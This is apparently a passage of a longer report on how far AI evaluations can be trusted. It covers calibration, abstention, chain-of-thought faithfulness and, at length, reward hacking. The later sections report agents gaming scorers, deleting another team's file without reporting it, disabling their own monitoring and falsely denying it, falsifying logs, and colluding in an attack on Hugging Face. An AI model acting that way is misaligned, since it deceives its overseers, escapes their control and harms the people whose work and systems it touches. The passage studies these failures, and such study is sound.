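Eight models each wrote one question, with an answer, in each of 44 areas of mathematics. The other models looked for faults in each question, and a single upheld objection removed it. They also tried to answer each question, and the model that wrote it could accept or object to their answers. Models not involved in the dispute voted on each objection. If the vote was not unanimous, people with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science ruled on the objection. This took about 90 hours of human work for a test with 352 questions and 2,464 attempted answers.

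The resulting ranking of the eight models correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with their results on mathematics contests written by people. It hardly changed when GPT-3.5, the weakest model, replaced the human referees. This is encouraging, but the models differed so much in ability that a referee could make quite a few mistakes without changing their order. The result therefore doesn't show that GPT-3.5 could reliably settle a particular dispute between two strong models.

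As in other exams that an AI sets, a model could still win by asking about a secret, such as the factors of an enormous number, because its own answer would survive every objection. If the referees correctly uphold an objection, the answer is wrong, but an answer that survives may still contain a mistake that no critic found. About 4% of pairs of surviving answers to the same question contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong.

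The method works only where people can recognise a mistake once somebody points it out. An AI critic could show a minister that a pension plan counts the same savings twice, but it couldn't point to a line in the plan that shows how a rejected reform would have turned out.

### What people can still add

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues measured how much ordinary people's judgment adds to a stronger model's in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They assembled 1,886 questions that tested knowledge, factual accuracy, understanding of long texts and the ability to detect deception. More than 420 people and GPT-5-mini answered them. On the 952 questions used for the main test, the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time and the model's answer was right 68.9% of the time.

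On 8.9% of the questions, the people were right and the model was wrong, so someone who always knew whose answer to use would have scored about 78%. The researchers' best method, which chose between the answers according to how confident each side was, scored 69.3%, a gain of about four questions that could easily be luck.

The difficulty was finding the questions that people could judge better than the model. On the deception questions, the model's confidence did not predict whether it was right. Yet people seemed to have the most to contribute on these questions, because they noticed social manipulation and signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the model was better at spotting technical threats.

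The participants were not experts, and GPT-5-mini is far from the strongest current model. Specialists might add more than these participants, though a stronger model would make fewer mistakes for them to catch.

### When checkers miss the same mistakes

Extra AI checkers help only if they catch different mistakes. Suppose each checker misses 10% of a system's errors, and half of those are errors that no model of that kind can detect. Three checkers would together miss about 5% of the errors, and so would a hundred. If their failures were independent, three would miss only 0.1%.

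Carro and colleagues found some evidence of this in panels of AI judges. They instructed about half the judges on each panel to hold a false belief about the topic, then had the panel read a debate and discuss it. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9% before discussion to 48.1% after, a drop that could be due to chance. In panels that mixed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Using seven copies instead of three did not significantly improve results.

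Judges in the minority often gave in to the majority, whichever side was right. In the seven-copy panels, those with the right answer abandoned it 16.5% of the time, while those with a wrong answer corrected it only 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels, they abandoned a right answer 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8% of the time. The researchers also gave the mixed judges different personal backgrounds, so the improvement may not come entirely from using different models.

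Debate can also fail when both sides share the same errors. Carro's and Kenton's teams each used one model to argue both sides. If that model tends to miss a certain kind of mistake, the side that should expose the mistake may miss it too, and the judge will hear an argument about something else.

Agreement between strong models is ambiguous for the same reason. In Marro and colleagues' benchmark, answers that survived critique from pairs of leading models contradicted each other at most 0.4% of the time. Marro's team suggests that fewer errors go undetected as models improve. That may be true, but two models also agree when they make the same mistake. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to detect the contradictions and to estimate how reliable the critics were, so errors it misses could distort both results.

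People can measure how much two systems' errors overlap by testing both on questions with known answers. If the systems answer the same 1,000 questions and each gets 100 wrong, they should share about 10 errors if their errors are independent. They will probably share more, because some questions are hard for every system. If they share 90, one will catch only about a tenth of the other's mistakes, however carefully it checks.

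## What a system's confidence, silence and explanations are worth

A system's stated confidence can differ from one answer to the next, so it could help users decide which answers to trust, which a single test score can't do. Suppose a system is right 70% of the time. A user who sees "95%" beside one answer and "50%" beside another could act on the first and get a second opinion on the other. That makes sense only if answers marked 95% are right more often than answers marked 50%.

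### Measuring calibration

To find out, researchers sort a system's answers into bins by stated confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |conf_b − acc_b|

Here n is the total number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, conf_b is their average stated confidence, and acc_b is the share that are right. An invented system with 100 answers might produce these results:

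| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 45 | 90% | 5 points | 2.5 points |
| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 15 points | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 20 | 7 | 35% | 15 points | 3 points |
| **All** | **100** | **70** | **70%** | | **10 points** |

The system is overconfident in every bin, but its confidence scores are still useful because answers with higher scores are right more often. A user who has seen the table can treat a stated confidence of 75% as 60%.

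Like the forecaster who says "30%" every morning, a system that gave all 100 answers 70% confidence would be perfectly calibrated but unhelpful, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. Its ECE would be zero, but its Brier score would be 0.21, worse than the 0.175 of the system in the table.

### How well current models do

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models to answer 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and give the probability that each answer was right. Some questions needed careful arithmetic or a mental picture of moving objects. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something the model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. These are the results for six of the models and one person:

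| | Right | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 8.6 points | 0.103 |
| GPT-5 (standard) | 76.6% | 6.7 points | 0.117 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 6.9 points | 0.103 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 14.1 points | 0.149 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 5.3 points | 0.105 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 12.4 points | 0.191 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 34.4 points | 0.367 |

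The human baseline is weak evidence about people in general because it comes from a single volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The models differ enough that users can't assume a new model's confidence is reliable. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for example, did far worse than older models from the same company.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated. Their evidence for this is thin, since Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 have the same Brier score to three decimal places. They also report that five models did worse than a person who guesses at random and gives 25% every time, who would expect a score of 0.1875. That sounds damning, but random guessers get a low penalty because they know they are usually wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 is one of the five. If it had given its average accuracy of 67.3% every time,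 it would have scored 0.220 instead of 0.191, so its confidence did help to separate right answers from wrong ones.

Stated confidence also seems to respond too little to how hard a question is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a set of questions whose difficulty depends on the margin of error allowed. With a margin of 20 years either way, models were underconfident, stating 80.5% confidence when their chance of being right was 92.0%, but they shifted toward overconfidence as the margin narrowed. Confidence tracked correctness more closely in reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Overconfidence on hard questions is a problem because people are least able to check those answers themselves and most need a warning.

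### Answering fewer questions

A system that is unsure can also abstain, or decline to answer. If the invented system answered only when its confidence was 95%, it would give 50 answers, 5 of them wrong. If it also answered when its confidence was 75%, it would give 30 more, 18 right and 12 wrong, for a total of 17 errors in 80 answers. Whether the extra answers are worth having depends on how much harm an error does.

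Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) measures this trade-off with factual questions that models may decline. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% right and a net score of 67, so it got about 12% wrong and left the other 9% unanswered or partly answered. Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. For Claude Fable 5.2 that works out at about 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%.

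A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. The small model LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, and a model that declined every question would score 0%. Gemini 4 Carbon can't have got more than about 66% of the questions right, or its net score would have put it in the top three. If it got 60% right, and so about 1.6% wrong, Claude Fable 5.2 would give 19 more right answers and about 10 more wrong ones per hundred questions. Gemini would then be the better choice for anyone who loses more than about 1.8 times as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one.

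### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models guess partly because of how people grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses somebody's birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, therefore scores slightly better on average than one that says "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth could give "I don't know" a lower mark than an answer with factual errors.

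The errors begin earlier, when a model first learns to imitate a large body of text. Nothing about a person's name predicts their birthday, so the model can't work out a birthday from a general rule. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect that at this stage the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to abstain, but developers who choose between versions by test scores will tend to favour the ones that guess.

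Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should announce a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 75% means a penalty of 3 points, and one of 90% means a penalty of 9.

A later article in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tests the idea on 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right, got 20.8% wrong and didn't answer the rest. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it made 3.7 times as many errors.

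GPT-5-mini had also tended to abstain on questions it was less likely to get right. When the researchers told it always to give its best guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Judging by the change in these totals, only about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave when it could abstain.

The researchers then had four stronger models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers differed. The percentages of wrong answers below are calculated from the article's rounded scores.

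| Model | Right, single answer | Wrong, single answer | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For GPT-5, the check removed 30 points of errors but also 7 points of right answers. Most users would probably welcome that, but every one of these models would drop on an ordinary leaderboard. Most of the remaining errors are ones a model made twice.

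It's harder to say how much of the guessing in current models comes from grading. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing maximises the score on a right-or-wrong test, but this doesn't show that developers' attention to such tests is the main cause. GPT-5-mini abstained on most questions even though those tests were widely used. Announcing the penalty for errors doesn't fully solve the problem. When the researchers told the four stronger models that they would lose the equivalent of 3 or 9 points for an error, all four still scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

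Changing the training may help more than changing the instructions. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), models received a reward for answering "I don't know" during training. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. Developers could adjust this trade-off by changing the size of the reward.

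### A program that contradicts its adviser

Some abstentions are unavoidable even for a system that never makes a mistake. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning at the same time. The theorem depends on strict definitions of these terms:

- A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim. On every problem it either answers correctly or abstains.
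- A group of people trust a system if every one of them assumes that it is accurate.
- A system has human-level reasoning if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

The proof uses a program, `contrary`, that asks the system, A, about `contrary` itself and then does the opposite of what A answers. In the simplest version, A always replies eventually and always gives the same answer to the same question.

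```
contrary:
    ask A: "Does contrary always stop?"
    if A answers "yes", run forever
    otherwise, stop
```

If A answers "yes", `contrary` runs forever, and if A answers "no", `contrary` stops, so either answer is false. An accurate system must therefore answer "don't know", in which case `contrary` stops.

A person who trusts A can reason that A never makes a false claim and that "yes" would be one, so A won't answer "yes" and `contrary` will stop. She has then proved something that A can't tell her, but her first premise depends on her trust in A. Without that premise, she has proved only that `contrary` stops if A is accurate. A could safely tell her that too, since it doesn't amount to answering "yes".

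In this simple version she could also run the program and watch it stop. Panigrahy and Sharan's full proof uses a program that accepts infinitely many inputs, so no number of test runs would settle whether it always stops, and she needs the premise. They extend the result to planning and to finding routes through enormous networks. In another version, the question is whether a program will still be running after T steps. The person's proof stays short however large T is, while an accurate system must either abstain or take nearly T steps to answer.

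### How much the theorem rules out

In practice, trust is usually partial. If the person is only 99% sure that A is accurate, her argument makes it at least 99% likely that `contrary` stops. That is an excellent reason to believe that it stops, but it isn't a proof, and the definition of human-level reasoning only requires A to solve what people can prove. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to her. It also doesn't apply to a system that has made even one false claim about a program.

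Panigrahy and Sharan also relax the requirement of perfect accuracy. In that version, if a system answers "it stops" with some probability, the program's true chance of stopping must be within 25 percentage points of that probability. Their new program queries the system many times with the same question, checks whether it answers "it stops" more than half the time, and does the opposite. The system can stay calibrated only by abstaining, although the program stops with a probability of at least 99%. The person must still assume outright that the system is calibrated, so the theorem does not cover partial trust.

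The same trick works on people. Suppose a machine asks Alice whether it will switch itself off by noon. If she presses "yes", it stays on all afternoon, and if she presses "no" or "pass", it switches off at once. An AI that assumes Alice never makes a false claim can prove that the machine will switch off by noon, but Alice can't truthfully press "yes", even if she understands the situation perfectly well. This doesn't show that she reasons less well than the AI, because the machine's design makes it impossible for her in particular to give the right answer. Panigrahy and Sharan say they aren't arguing that human reasoning is superior overall.

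That makes their claim more modest than an older one by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose. Kurt Gödel had proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough to express arithmetic can't prove some true statements. Lucas and Penrose argued that people can see the truth of these statements, so human mathematicians must have insights no machine can have. A central objection is that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound. If a machine reasoned exactly as Penrose does, he could see the truth of its unprovable statement only if he already knew that this way of reasoning never leads to a contradiction.

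Panigrahy and Sharan avoid the objection by explicitly assuming the missing knowledge. Their proof works, but the assumption limits what follows from it. A developer could train a new system to handle the old system's `contrary`, and the new system would have a `contrary` of its own. But almost no question that people bring to an AI is about a device built to contradict the AI's answer. If a system answers "don't know" to a finance minister's question about pensions, a Gödel-style argument doesn't explain why.

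### Reasoning written for the reader

Many models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps let the model do more computation and tend to improve its answers. Readers often also take them as an account of how the model reached its answer, but that account may be wrong.

Researchers can test such an account by changing the question slightly and comparing the model's responses. Suppose a model answers B to a chemistry question, then switches to C when told that a professor favours C. If the written steps for C cover only the chemistry, they leave out what changed the answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Anthropic and by James Chua and Owain Evans, among others, as evidence that written reasoning can be unfaithful, meaning that it misrepresents the process behind the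 answer.

A model's written reasoning is not always faithful, but that doesn't mean it is usually misleading. Someone who reads it for signs of cheating will still catch any cheating the model writes down, but can't treat the absence of such signs as proof that the model didn't cheat. Ordinary users often see less than the full reasoning, because many products hide the steps, have a smaller model summarise them, or show only a label such as "analysing".

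Lack and colleagues, in a November 2026 paper, worry mainly about the effect on readers. They argue that phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make a system look as if it thinks and understands. This alone doesn't make people defer to it, since, as they point out, humans also think, and nobody would ask many of them to calculate a drug dose. People defer when they also believe that the system knows more than they do, and decades of publicity about machines beating experts have encouraged that belief.

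The paper is an argument rather than an experiment, but it cites evidence from several studies. In one, people trusted an answer more when it came with an apparent explanation, even when the explanation's content was random. In another, some participants who saw an AI's explanation contradict known medical facts concluded that "the model must know something I don't". In dermatology experiments that included explanations written by language models, lay people were more likely to accept the advice uncritically, while experienced doctors were better at resisting incorrect advice.

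This is decent evidence that people can trust explanations more than they should, but weaker evidence about chains of thought in particular. A direct test would give two groups the same answers, show the reasoning to only one group, and count how often each group accepted the wrong answers. Lack and colleagues acknowledge that visible reasoning doesn't necessarily increase deference.

They nevertheless recommend actively discouraging people from asking models for reasons. That seems too strong, because it overlooks readers who can check the reasons. A proof is just as valid if the AI didn't find the theorem that way, and an economist can spot a mistake in a model's argument for a pension reform only if the argument is there to read. The recommendation makes more sense for readers who can't check the steps, because they can only treat the reasoning as a sign of the system's competence, and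 fluent writing is a poor sign of that.

Even a perfectly faithful explanation wouldn't solve the problem for those readers, because it can accurately describe how a model reached a wrong answer. Following the philosopher Alex John London, Lack and colleagues prefer the standard that doctors apply to drugs. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing precisely how they work, because good trials have found that the drugs help a particular group of patients. By that standard, a good trial showing that an AI can find pneumonia on chest scans would give doctors a reason to use it for pneumonia. But a doctor impressed by its explanations might also use it for a rare lung disease that the trial didn't include.

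## Why good results on a test may not carry over to use

A good trial gives a doctor reason to trust a system's next answer only if the next patient resembles the patients in the trial and the system behaves as it did during the trial. A system can fail even on ordinary patients if it got its results in ways that don't work outside the trial.

### Rare cases

Suppose a system is right in 95% of all cases, but in only 40% of a rare kind that makes up 5% of them. A person is right in 90% of all cases and 80% of the rare ones. In 1,000 cases, they would do this well:

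| | Common cases (950) | Rare cases (50) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 930 right (97.9%) | 20 right (40%) | 950 |
| Person | 860 right (90.5%) | 40 right (80%) | 900 |
| System on common cases, person on rare ones | 930 right | 40 right | 970 |

People who can't tell rare cases from common ones should use the system for everything, but those who know that a case is rare should ask a person about it.

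Often people can only guess whether a case is rare. If the probability that it is rare is r, the system is right with probability 0.979(1 − r) + 0.4r, and the person with probability 0.905(1 − r) + 0.8r. The person is more likely to be right when r is above about 15.6%, so a warning sign can be useful without being conclusive. Suppose 80% of rare cases and 10% of common ones involve an odd symptom. Then 40 of the 50 rare cases and 95 of the 950 common ones have it, so a patient with the symptom has about a 30% chance of being a rare case and should see the person. If the symptom doesn't otherwise affect how hard a case is, sending all 135 of these patients to the person raises the number of correct answers from 950 to 959.

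The person can also be the better choice for the whole caseload. In a hospital where 20% of cases are of the rare kind, the system would be right 86% of the time and the person 88%. Even at the original 5%, the better choice depends on how much harm each mistake does. Per 1,000 cases, the system makes 20 mistakes on common cases and 30 on rare ones, while the person makes 90 and 10. The person is therefore the better choice if a mistake on a rare case does more than 3.5 times as much harm as one on a common case.

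A test can easily miss a weakness like this. A hundred test cases would include about five rare ones. If the system got two of the five right, its true success rate on rare cases could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%, a range too wide to show whether it is better or worse than the person. With 1,000 test cases, the margin of error would shrink to about 14 points, but only if the testers knew which cases to count separately. Some tests leave out awkward cases altogether, as MIRA's did with patients whom the emergency doctors had misdiagnosed.

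### Uneven ability

People who are good at one task are often good at related ones, but this is less true of AI systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents completed research tasks without help. In October they completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs (the long computations that produce a model) but 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

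Both kinds of work belong to the same field, and the same researchers might do both. But a team whose tasks were 80% monitoring and 20% model-serving code would see a 68% success rate, while a team with the opposite mix would see 36%.

The headline figure also depends on which tasks people hand over. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) describes them as "delegated" tasks, and researchers who work with agents every day presumably learn what to delegate. Some of the rise since March could therefore come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks rather than from improvements in the agents. Researchers may instead have begun delegating harder tasks, in which case the rise understates the agents' improvement.

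A higher success rate doesn't always justify less checking. Code that doesn't work often fails as soon as somebody runs it, but an agent that overlooks a problem in a training run may leave no sign of it, so a 21% failure rate in monitoring could do more damage than a 75% failure rate in coding.

### How training can teach a system to game the score

A system may have earned its test score without doing the task, so good results may not carry over even when the new cases look just like the old ones. In reinforcement learning, a developer gives a model tasks, scores its attempts, and adjusts it to make whatever led to high scores more likely. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that developers must design these tasks carefully, or the model may settle on an unintended solution that also scores well. Researchers call this reward hacking.

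Suppose a model writes programs and earns a point for each one that passes a set of tests. At first, 98% of its attempts are honest, and 30% of those pass. The other 2% exploit a fault in the tests. These programs are useless, but 90% of them pass. After each round, the developer trains the model to imitate the attempts that passed. Exploits pass three times as often as honest attempts, so the ratio of exploits to honest attempts triples every round.

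After five rounds, 83% of the attempts are exploits. The pass rate has risen from 31% to 80%, while the share of programs that work has fallen from 29% to 5%. A developer who looks only at the pass rate will wrongly think the training is going very well.

Real training would also improve the honest attempts, and if they passed the test as often as the exploits did, the exploits would stop becoming more common. Exploits therefore have the biggest advantage on tasks that the model can't yet do properly, and on impossible tasks only an exploit can earn a reward.

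### Why greater ability makes gaming harder to notice

A weak model might game a programming test by printing the expected answers, which a reviewer would spot at once. A stronger model can find faults in the test that its designers didn't know about and write a long, plausible program that exploits them. The experiments on persuaded evaluators showed a related problem: people approved more answers after the model was trained, although the answers were hardly more accurate.

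*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects cases of reward hacking that took considerable skill. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found and decoded the answers on the internet. NIST calls this "solution contamination", because the agent uses information that wouldn't be available in the real situation the test imitates. Unlike with contaminated training data, the agent finds the answers during the test. If a model passes 80% of a test's tasks and 15% of those passes come from cheating, it has legitimately passed only 68%, which is the better guide to how it will do on work with no answers online.

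Asking a model whether it cheated on a test is not a reliable way to find out. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

Counts of cheating therefore include only the cheating that somebody detected. NIST had people confirm each case in its own analysis, but says it may have missed others. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, and describes a benchmark that plants known loopholes in coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This gives a reliable count for the planted loopholes, but a very capable agent might still find one that nobody planted.

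### Cheating rates in December 2026

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model's rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
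| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating included tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermined it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

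That example could just as well be carelessness or excessive zeal, so the rates measure something broader than gaming a score. The broader measure is probably more useful for deciding whether to give an agent access to shared files, but it combines behaviors that may have different causes, which makes it harder to explain why agents misbehave.

The differences between the best models are uncertain. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so it might be about as good as GPT-6.2 Sol or considerably worse. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. It pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

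The strongest models are among those with the lowest measured rates of cheating, so greater ability doesn't have to mean more cheating. Their cheating may just be harder to detect, but that seems unlikely to explain most of a gap this large, since deleting another team's file is easy to spot.

Even at a cheating rate of 0.8%, an agent that does 100 independent tasks like these has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once. The rate also depends on the tasks, not just the model. On Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which offers agents shortcuts such as skipping a verification step, the lowest rate among 13 leading models was 0%. MIRI cites a finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at some tasks in an early version of another test, MirrorCode. A company whose tasks are harder than Gray Swan's, or easier to cheat at, should expect a different rate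 from the one in the table.

### Agents that can see one another's work

Many tests examine one agent at a time, but companies increasingly use agents in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on the difference this makes, using six leading models and 20,111 agents.

When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Even on a new problem with no earlier work on display, 70% of agents who had previously seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who hadn't. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, and only 2% of the others did.

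The instructions may have sounded like permission to do whatever passed the tests, so 33% is a poor estimate of how often agents cheat under ordinary instructions. The comparisons are stronger evidence, because some of the experiments changed only the label on the cheat that an agent saw. An agent could therefore cheat rarely when tested alone and often in a team, even with the same model and task.

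### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI put tens of thousands of agents through a cybersecurity evaluation in which each was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them, not to steal the answers.

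The agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by mistake. As in the training example, they could get a high score only by cheating. Many also assumed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, so they looked for ways to falsify the record. METR understands that OpenAI had not set up such a check, so answers the agents had already obtained improperly would have passed anyway.

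At most about 6% of the agents took part in the message exchange, so a small trial could easily have missed behaviour that depended on agents finding one another. The attempts to hide evidence were also a change for the worse. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which runs up to June, found no cases in which agents had effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from their logs. In the July incident, about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained falsified passages, though all the falsification it saw was small in scale.

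METR's account has limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also focused on the agents that had joined the exchange, so the report has little information on what the other agents, which were the majority, did with their impossible tasks.

Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, counts this among three major incidents that year in which agents got out of their test environments. In another, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to work together on their tasks. In the third, agents created fake human identities during an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, reports that models from both companies were involved. Moody calls the word "rogue" an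 unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures the important issues. He has a point, because the word suggests a rebellion and leaves open what the agents were trying to do.

### Pursuing the score, or just not giving up

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training on human feedback, worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. In a November 2026 talk, he said there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Forbes Australia covered the talk in *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell*.

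Cheating on a test is far from taking over, but the same tendency could lead to both. If a system consistently acts to raise its score, it has a reason to influence whatever determines the score. A weak system can only exploit a faulty test, but a much stronger one might be able to interfere with the people who run the tests, and would have a reason to if they were likely to mark it down or switch it off.

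In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks this could be "benign" over-persistence but has no satisfying explanation.

Several facts about the Hugging Face attack fit this reading. The trouble started with impossible tasks, and one of the models involved was an internal one that OpenAI calls highly persistent. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot". A reader replied that the explanation may be simpler, since communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator can all become useful to a system that is trying very hard to finish a task.

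Users' complaints also suggest that good test results may not carry over to use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of agents misbehaving, of which an AI classifier labelled 43.4% as overeagerness and 6.0% as reward hacking. This is weak evidence about causes, because nobody has verified the reports and users can report only what they notice. They soon notice when an agent deletes their files, but they may miss successful reward hacking because it looks like good work.

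Misunderstood permission can't explain every case, because METR found agents that recognised the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway. Over-persistence could still explain their behaviour, but "benign" would then be a poor description of it. An agent that won't accept that a task is impossible may submit work that only looks finished, which is bad for its user whatever the cause.

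### What would separate the two explanations

The explanations predict different behavior in other situations. Over-persistence should cause trouble mainly when an agent can't finish its task by legitimate means. An agent that pursues the score should cause trouble whenever it can score higher by doing something other than the intended task, even if the task is easy. Researchers could test these predictions by changing one thing at a time.

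| Change | If the agent is over-persistent | If it pursues the score |
|---|---|---|
| The best way to do the task earns a lower score | It does the task | It takes the higher score |
| The task is easy, but cheating earns a few extra points | It rarely cheats | It often cheats |
| The instructions clearly forbid the shortcut | It mostly stops | It stops only if breaking the rule would cost it points |
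| Nobody scores the work | It pushes just as hard | It takes fewer shortcuts |

The last comparison is the hardest to carry out because an agent trained on scored tasks may act as if every task is scored. An agent could also be both persistent and drawn to high scores, and its results would then fall between the columns.

Some of Vaid's results don't fit either explanation well. Most agents copied a cheat labelled "rejected". An agent that had merely misunderstood the rules should have learned from the label, and one that wanted points should have tried something else. Perhaps the agents were imitating whatever they saw. If so, removing failed cheats from the shared record might be enough to fix the problem.

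Evidence about how gaming spreads from one task to another is more favourable to Christiano. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* used 8,993 tasks to test whether models that learn to cheat when little is at stake also cheat when the stakes are high, and found that they do. Faisal describes research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. These results show that a habit of gaming can spread, but not that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had acquired one.

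Training records could help settle that. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants outside researchers to examine, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. Records showing that models had repeatedly earned rewards by fooling their graders would support Christiano's explanation, while rewards for honestly finishing very long tasks would fit over-persistence better. Outsiders can try the comparisons in the table on any public model, but only the developer has the training records. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months.

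## What happens when people work with a system better than they are

An obvious safeguard against failures not found in testing is to have a person review a system's answers and override any that look wrong. Whether this improves the final answers depends on which ones the person overrides.

### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a doctor who reviews its answers overrides 100 of them. In those 100 cases, the AI was right in 70, the doctor in 25, and neither in five. The doctor has fixed 25 mistakes and introduced 70, so the final answers are right in 855 cases, or 85.5%, compared with 90% for the AI alone.

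In general, if the AI's overall accuracy is a and the person overrides a share v of all cases, the team's accuracy is

a + v(hₒ − aₒ),

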